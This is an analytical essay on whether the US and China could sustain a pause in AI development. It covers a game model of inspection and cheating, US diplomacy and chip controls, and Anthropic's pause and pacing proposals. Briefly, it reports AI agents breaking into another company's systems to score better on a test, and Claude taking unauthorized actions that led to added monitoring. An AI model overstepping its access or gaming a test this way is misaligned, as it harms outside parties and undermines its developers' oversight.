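The leader could use a pause to learn how to make AI safer. The model starts from an AI Futures Project example in which one country develops AI without restraint and the risk that it escapes human control is 75 percent. When two countries race, the risk of catastrophe in the model is 80 percent. That risk falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for twelve months.

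For the first year, the leader can get nearly all the benefit by pausing alone, which is the closest AI comes to Olson's privileged group in this model. After that, it can't keep pausing alone without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent.

These figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the first country to build AI better than top human experts somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent, because the follower still finishes its own, less careful program.

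### The temptation to cheat

Gan then treats the agreement as a game in which each country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4. The two countries share control equally if they both pause or both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
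| One advances in secret and the other does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 for the cheat, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

For example, if both countries pause, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half of the control, which is worth 3 in total. Pausing itself lowers the payoff by 0.2, so each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 each.

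Monitoring changes the calculation. If a country cheats, inspectors detect it at an average rate of m times per month, and each country pays 27m in advance for the system. The response window, w, is the time during which detection is still useful. When the follower cheats, w is the time it needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

A leader that learns of a breach in time will resume development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Its threat to resume is therefore easier to believe than Plan A's threat to destroy data centers, which would ruin both economies.

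A cheat escapes detection during the window with probability e^(−mw), and then gains 2.2 compared with a race. Honest cooperation gains it 1.5. Monitoring deters cheating if

e^(−mw) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5, which means m ≥ 0.383 / w

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so consent requires

27m ≤ 1.5, which means m ≤ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If the window is shorter, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

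At the start of the pause the window is twelve months, so m must be at least 0.0319. That costs each country 0.86 and leaves it 0.64 better off than in a race. Inspectors would still take 31 months on average to discover a breach, and would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it within twelve. This is enough to make cheating no better than complying, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even at the consent limit of 0.0556, it would succeed 51 percent of the time. A government that wanted to be safe from a breakout, and not just to make one unprofitable, would need more inspectors than its rival would agree to pay for.

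### Why time runs out

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore takes less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed, m | Cost to each country | Covered by the gain of 1.5? |
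|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Plan A, by comparison, would hold AI at the level of top experts for five years. An inspection standard can also become too slow as the pause goes on. If inspectors were certain to find any breach within ten months, the leader would be safe at the start, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader before the inspectors reported it.

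Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement. At half the cost, the critical window is 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. By then, the time left in the example's 36-month pause is shorter than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could pass it. At twice the cost, the countries would never begin the pause. At the original cost, if the leader needs two months to restart, the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

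Computing power may grow more slowly than the example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. But Forethought points out that under Plan A a cheat could also use techniques that researchers had published and governments had banned. The model leaves out the growing stock of such techniques, and including it would shorten the window. Forethought's alternative is to stop building data centers and chip factories. That would address the growth in computing power, which is the only reason the window shrinks in the model.

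Another remedy is for the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors checking that it does. In the example, this makes a joint pause about a third less dangerous. The payoff from cooperation then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the pause can last until month 25.5. This holds as long as checking the safety work adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

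The risks in the game are milder than those in the simulations of development, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The agreement is more fragile under the simulated risks, so greater danger does not always make a pause easier to sustain. At first, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. If unrestrained development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries have so little to gain from a pause that cooperation ends almost immediately.

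### Does dominance help?

A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind and borrowing nothing, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 2.35. That is well above the gain of 1.5, so they would not agree to a pause. They could begin one if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once, and a pause could work only if a small lead were harmless. If a cheat needed a twelve-month lead to win, for example, cooperation could last until month 12.4.

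These results support part of hegemonic stability theory, but for a reason that Kindleberger and Gilpin did not give. A large lead gives the leader time to respond, so a pause needs less monitoring, whoever pays for the monitoring. The leader could lengthen that time by guarding its discoveries better. Halving the rate at which the follower borrows them would extend the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months.

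Dominance also makes the follower less willing to cooperate. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in a race instead of 50 percent, the follower would have less to lose from being caught and less to gain from cooperating. The last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 percent to month 2.9. A real lead would probably both lengthen the window and improve the leader's prospects in a race. Gan notes that these effects work against each other, but the model does not combine them.

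The model also assumes that a pause leaves the follower with half of the control. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade. In the model, the follower's consent is sensitive to its share of control. Suppose it expects half of the control in a race but only 40 percent under a pause. Cooperation is then worth 2.14 to it, a gain of 1.14. Cheating is also more tempting, so deterrence uses up 1.48 even on the first day. The follower refuses because this exceeds the gain.

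### What if the leader pays?

In Gan's game, each country pays for its own monitoring. The next calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the same payoffs to test whether a leader could save a pause by also paying some of its rival's costs.

Suppose monitoring costs the follower 54 per unit instead of 27, perhaps because it has to import more of the equipment. Then m must be 0.0319 at the start of the pause.

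| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the pause | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cost of monitoring | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Left over | 0.64 | −0.22 |

The follower refuses, although the two countries together would gain 0.42. If the leader pays the follower slightly more than 0.22 toward its costs, both are better off than in a race. Because the leader pays before either country decides whether to comply, the payment does not make cheating more attractive. It works the same way as the ozone fund.

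The payment sustains the pause for just under six months. By then the window has shrunk to about 10.3 months, and the necessary monitoring costs the two countries more than their combined gain of 3.0.

A subsidy adds nothing when the two countries have equal costs and equal gains. Each has 0.64 to spare at the start and runs out at month 18.9, so neither has anything left to give when the other needs it. Paying for a rival's inspectors helps only when one country carries more of the burden or gets more of the benefit. For example, a follower that expects only 40 percent of the control under a pause would fall short by 0.34. The leader would gain 1.86 and could cover that shortfall, but the combined gain would run out within a month.

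The leader would lengthen the pause more by spending its money on better monitoring technology, since halving the cost of monitoring for both countries adds at least a year.

### What the model assumes

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The finding that a time limit exists is more robust than the date given for it. If full-speed progress from automated programming to top-expert AI takes 36 months instead of 18, the limit moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

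The model derives how long the follower needs to catch up, but it assumes that the follower has twelve months to answer a breakout by the leader. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. A trailing power has good reason to worry about this, since the leader has more chips to cheat with.

The game also treats being overtaken as a defeat, which may be wrong. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's paused models, but the leader would still reach top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. In this example, a breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack or coerce the leader.

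Inspectors' findings in the game are always true and public, but real inspectors might raise false alarms, and governments might keep what they learned to themselves. The model also covers only one round of decisions, whereas repeated renewals could make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose.

Racing remains an equilibrium even when a pause would benefit both countries. If each expects the other to advance, neither can do better by pausing alone, however much they have spent on monitoring. The calculations show when a pause can hold, but not how two suspicious governments would come to expect each other to pause.

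Finally, the cost of monitoring includes money and other resources but not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason that arms control is rare. At the start of the pause, each country has only 0.64 left after paying for monitoring. A government that expected to lose more than that by exposing its chips, models or military plans would refuse, even though the agreement met the conditions for both deterrence and consent.

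## What the United States has done as the leading AI power

Gan's model assumes that the leader will pause whenever pausing would leave it better off. Kindleberger's account of the 1930s is a reason to doubt this, because the United States was able to lead then but mostly chose not to. Since 2023, what it could do on AI has also differed from what it has been willing to do.

### How large the lead is

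In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but not enough chips. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

One pair of sites is not enough to work out the national totals, because a country can make up for small data centers by building more of them. But Plan A also starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

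The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months. Computing power on this scale has not given the United States a long lead, partly because American discoveries spread. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a 2026 memo that Chinese entities were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

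The United States therefore qualifies as a hegemon in computing power but not in model quality. It could supply most of a monitoring network by itself, but it would find it hard to compel a country only a few months behind to stop.

The American government also controls less of this wealth than it did in 1944, when the Treasury owned the gold that backed its position. Private companies own the data centers and the models. China can interrupt commerce as well. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026 (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Gilpin's hegemon can threaten to cut others off with little fear of retaliation, but the United States cannot do that to China.

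### From safety institutes to a rejection of global governance

The Biden administration came closest to Kindleberger's kind of leadership. It announced a government AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain was setting up its own. A year later it hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The network's ten founding members, nine countries and the European Union, planned to develop shared methods for testing models, which would be a public good once published.

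China was not a member. The network therefore resembled the postwar economic institutions, which the United States built with friendly countries and without its main rival. American and Chinese officials met separately in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the meeting did not lead to regular talks.

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but the Trump administration and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

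At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". By then, China had proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The day before Kratsios spoke, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them.

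This episode is the most favorable to hegemonic stability theory because the leading power offered to supply verification to everybody. But Trump gave no design, budget or timetable, and the AI talks that his government later opened with China had a different agenda. The system would have used AI to carry out inspections without inspecting AI itself, so the United States would have accepted no new limit on its own AI development. Other countries would also have needed some way to check the system, particularly if Americans had built it.

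### An American proposal for an alert channel

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may have been the best way to persuade skeptics in Washington, but Coe and Vaynman would expect a weaker party to fear giving its rival this kind of insight.

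The United States took the initiative that autumn. Bessent and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on September 20, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026)). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

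Both governments announced on September 26 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks concern only systems smarter than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the technology artificial intelligence throughout.

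American officials quickly limited what the agreement meant. Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

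China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)) and asked for more of it. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). The trailing power was asking for rules that the leading power was declining to write, whereas hegemonic stability theory would predict that the stronger state proposes the rules and the weaker ones hold back.

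That does not make China more committed than the United States. A country in second place gains from rules that slow the leader down, and it gives up nothing by calling for them. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Wang did not offer to open a Chinese data center to anyone.

### Has the dialogue met, and has it discussed verification?

The United States and China have held at least one modest AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the first took place during the trade talks before the summit (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), which explains why both governments called the November session the "next" one.

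The November session is harder to trace, but it does not appear to have met by late that month. On October 8 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, would not give a date or confirm that senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still pending on November 17, two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. A week later, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as planned for that month. The Board of Trade, a joint body the same leaders set up that year to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting on November 13.

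Neither government included verification of limits on AI development in the published agenda. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the alert channel and said the dialogue as a whole was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

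The fullest Chinese account is Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprints an article by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. People involved on the Chinese side told its author that time had been short in September, so they had left the specific issues for November. The article lists three:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information;
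- how to place AI within wider exchanges between the two countries, and let more countries be heard.

On the second point, the article goes further than Bessent did, arguing that the channel cannot rely on spoken promises and that a side that fails to report should face consequences. This is the closest either country's public discussion came to enforcement, though the article is commentary and not a negotiating position.

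Abiri proposed that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could make AI safer without any agreement to stop, and each country could apply them to its own companies.

The channel was still mostly undefined. The White House had not said what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

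Even a well-run channel would do little to detect a breakout. It relies on each government to report its own accidents, and a government secretly training a forbidden model would not report it. The channel is much better suited to a model that escapes its developer's control, because each government would then want the other to know quickly and to believe that nobody intended an attack.

It could still be a useful first step. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. MIRI's staged proposal likewise starts with declarations and shared information. Officials who have already agreed on what a serious incident is and exchanged telephone numbers would have less to work out in a crisis.

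### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate in preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

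The main AI result was a pledge about weapons, which Bessent announced in two versions on CNBC the next day. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, since it would allow an AI system to choose targets in a small engagement without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

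The pledge would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count warheads or chips, but it is much harder to tell whether an officer thought about an AI system's recommendation before approving it. Both governments may keep the pledge anyway, because neither wants a machine to start a war. A pledge of this kind works when each side would behave that way without it, whereas a pause would require behavior that each side is tempted to abandon.

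Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do with" the military pledge. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The administration sees no conflict between these positions. It wants to cooperate on preventing accidents and misunderstandings while it tries to win. This is coherent, but it rules out an agreement in which the United States would stop trying to win.

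### Do chip controls enforce an order or protect a lead?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. By November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under license was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also covered data centers in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The government has also applied its export powers to models, in a directive on two systems made by the American company Anthropic.

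On Gilpin's account, these export controls might be what a hegemon does to maintain order. They would help with some parts of a pause. They slow the growth of China's computing power, which in Gan's model gives the leader more time to respond to a breach. Export licenses create records of where chips have gone, which inspectors would need. The restriction on rented computing closes a route that a cheating developer could use under any agreement.

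This reading is hard to support because the controls have no rule to enforce. The nuclear suppliers withheld technology under a treaty that set out what other countries had to do to receive it. American officials have not named a limit on AI development that China could accept in exchange for better chips, and the United States observes no such limit itself. In his own explanation, Bessent refers to keeping a lead.

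The controls have also been too inconsistent to look like the enforcement of a principle. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, then allowed them a few months later. That December Trump approved sales of the H200, on condition that the US government receive a quarter of the proceeds. A state that sells exemptions from its own security rules is closer to the "predatory" hegemon that Gilpin thought the United States was becoming. Bessent had spoken of disagreement between his department and the Commerce Department over the restrictions, though he played it down in November.

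Denying a rival chips gives the leader something to offer later, but the offer can lose its value. In the example used earlier, a trailing power gains 9 from a pause and loses 10 by being frozen in second place, so it needs at least 1 more before it will join. Suppose the leader promises chips worth 3, and the trailing power believes the chance of continued delivery is p. The promise is then worth 3p, and the trailing power joins if p is above one third. If its own factories improve until American chips would add only 1.25, p must be above 0.8. Once the chips would add less than 1, the trailing power won't join even if it fully believes the promise.

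China seems to be moving toward self-sufficiency in chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. If he is right that they are many years behind, American chips will remain attractive for some time. But each new restriction gives China another reason to become self-sufficient and makes it less likely to believe that the United States would keep supplying chips. The controls may therefore strengthen the American position in an AI race while eroding the most valuable side payment the United States could make to end it, which is access to American chips.

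Chinese officials object to the controls on broader grounds. Three days before the summit, Mao Ning rejected political divisions in AI and called for governments to work together on governing it (EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026)). China's own restrictions on rare earths weaken her statement as a matter of principle, but they don't make an American promise of chips more credible.

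The evidence so far fits a country protecting its lead better than one enforcing an international order. If the United States offered to relax specific export controls in return for specific, checkable limits on both countries, that would change this judgment and show China what the controls were for.

### What an American president can promise

Every American commitment to China described here rests on a statement by the current administration. None is a treaty requiring Senate approval, so a later president could drop them all immediately. The Geneva talks lapsed under a new president, and the safety institute survived the change of administration only with a new name and purpose.

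Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant this as reassurance, but his term ends in January 2029 and a pause might have to last much longer. The two leaders' trade truce, which they extended in September by only two months, better indicates how far ahead they have been willing to commit. Ikenberry's solution is for the leading power to tie its successors to institutions, which the administration has rejected on principle.

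A law would be harder to undo. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November 2026 the magazine Reason argued that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal.

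A narrower law has somewhat better prospects, since Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November. Casar has said that a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

An American ban would stop only American companies, which is the worst case for the leader in the earlier inequality. Yet the nuclear test ban began in much the same way, with the moratorium Congress passed in 1992. Congress would give up far more by stopping AI development than it did in 1992, and it would probably first want evidence that China was ready to stop too.

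Some of the pressure may come from outside the federal government. In an article reprinted by Wallstreetcn, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said that Washington might move slowly and that California could go first in building trust and a framework of rules. Most of the leading American developers are in California, including Anthropic, which has made a conditional offer to pause. But a state cannot sign a treaty with China or send inspectors there.

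### The goods supplied, offered and refused

The table lists eleven services and commitments that a working pause would need or could build on. The United States has supplied two, offered or agreed to four that are not yet known to work, refused two, and never offered the other three. The six it has supplied, offered or agreed to burden it little, and none would slow an American company down, so under Olson's test we would expect them even from a leader with no interest in a pause.

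| Governance good | Status at the start of December 2026 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods for testing models, among allies | Supplied | Network of safety institutes, first meeting in 2024 |
| Talks with China on AI risk | Supplied | Geneva in 2024, and one session in September 2026 |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Agreed | No public definition of an incident and no published procedure |
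| Exchange of testing methods with China | Offered | On Bessent's list for the dialogue |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed | Two versions of the pledge, and no means of checking either |
| Verification of the biological weapons ban | Offered | Announced in 2025 without a design |
| Global rules for AI | Refused | Paris and the UN in 2025, Shenzhen in 2026 |
| The most advanced chips for China | Refused | Sales stop at the H200 |
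| Inspections to check a limit on AI development | Never offered | Absent from both countries' published agendas |
| A planned response to a breach | Never offered | No stated procedure even after an incident alert |
| A halt to its own frontier development | Never offered | Trump reluctant to add even new guardrails |

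## Anthropic's conditional offer to pause

The US government has never offered to halt American AI development, but the private companies that carry it out could in principle stop. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### What the company promised

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the offer near the end of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article mostly about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Favaro and Clark thought full self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready, though they did not consider it inevitable.

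They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. If systems existed to verify a halt, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier did the same. The company's research institute would help build such systems. It would also bring together officials, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies, and publish the results of their discussions.

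Anthropic's "we expect" is a forecast, which the company can revise. Anthropic set no deadline or budget for the verification work and did not offer outsiders access to its own training runs. Favaro and Clark also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge disputes, although they said any credible pause must settle all three.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a firmer commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped it on the grounds that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Favaro and Clark similarly argued that a company could immediately pause on its own, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead.

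The condition is understandable, but a conditional offer doesn't start a pause by itself. If every developer promised to stop once the others had, they could all go on waiting. The condition is also harder to meet when there are more developers. If four others must stop, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so in a way that outsiders can check, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent. Anthropic also can't make an offer on behalf of OpenAI or Google, whereas Hughes could offer in 1921 to stop work in every American shipyard.

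### The case for a longer American lead

Three weeks before the offer, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. The paper called for the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in AI capabilities. To do this, governments would stop chip smuggling, close China's access to foreign data centers and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. They would also act against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and imitate them. Anthropic complained that these attacks let Chinese companies "free-ride" on American research, the complaint Gilpin expected a leading power to make.

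Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It argued that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate.

Gan's model only partly supports this, because a longer lead gives the leader more time to respond but can make the follower less willing to cooperate. Anthropic also wanted the lead so that democracies could set the rules for AI. A Chinese official who read the paper and then the June offer could reasonably suspect that the pause was meant to come after the United States had pulled further ahead.

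### From pausing to pacing

Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that on July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. OpenAI had paused its own training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score better on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

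Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on September 1. It had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions so it could add monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company now called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

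Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained what he meant by pacing on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slower progress, not a halt, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same sort of access that employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
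- the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. This goes well beyond the June offer, because people outside the company can now check some of what it says about itself.

The company's position on pausing, however, became less encouraging. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A company can consistently offer to pause on a condition it thinks will never be met, but a rival deciding whether to rely on the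 June offer would notice that the company's head did not want a pause.

Amodei instead proposed a law with a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies maintain the waiting periods throughout the acceleration of AI research.

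| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run, the first stage of building a model | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

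Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but thought safety would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. By his estimates, Anthropic's own measures are too small to send that signal.

### How the offer looked from Shanghai

On June 17, five researchers at an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai published the fullest Chinese response to the offer, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It gives one center's view and is not a statement of government policy.

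The researchers first considered Anthropic's financial interests. On June 1, the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, just after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The researchers argued that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors, and that its evidence of danger also advertised its technical lead to investors. Five days after offering to pause, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

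The releases did not break the offer, since no other developer had stopped. They do show that the offer had not yet required Anthropic to give anything up. The timing of the listing is weaker evidence of motive, because the company had warned about AI risks for years. In September, Amodei acknowledged that such warnings had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and said that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

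The researchers also noted that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Anthropic's work for American intelligence is harder to explain to a Chinese audience. Researchers at Fudan University cited a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers pointed out that these limits mainly protect people in the United States. The situation resembles the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq.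 China would have good reason to distrust verification tools from a company that was also helping to plan cyberattacks, possibly against China.

The researchers' broadest objection was that nobody could check or enforce a pause among companies. A developer could announce that it had slowed down and continue in private. Eight American technology companies had agreed in May to put AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, where outsiders would see even less. The researchers wrote that without enforcement by states, corporate proposals might become "instruments of geopolitical competition".

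Parts of their account are inaccurate. They wrote that Anthropic had warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, but Favaro and Clark gave no such warning. They also treated a request for the option to pause as a call to pause. They argued that a pause could not cover thousands of start-ups and university laboratories, but very few of these have enough computing power to train a frontier model. The point about enforcement still holds despite these errors, and Anthropic largely concedes it by leaving two of its three steps to governments.

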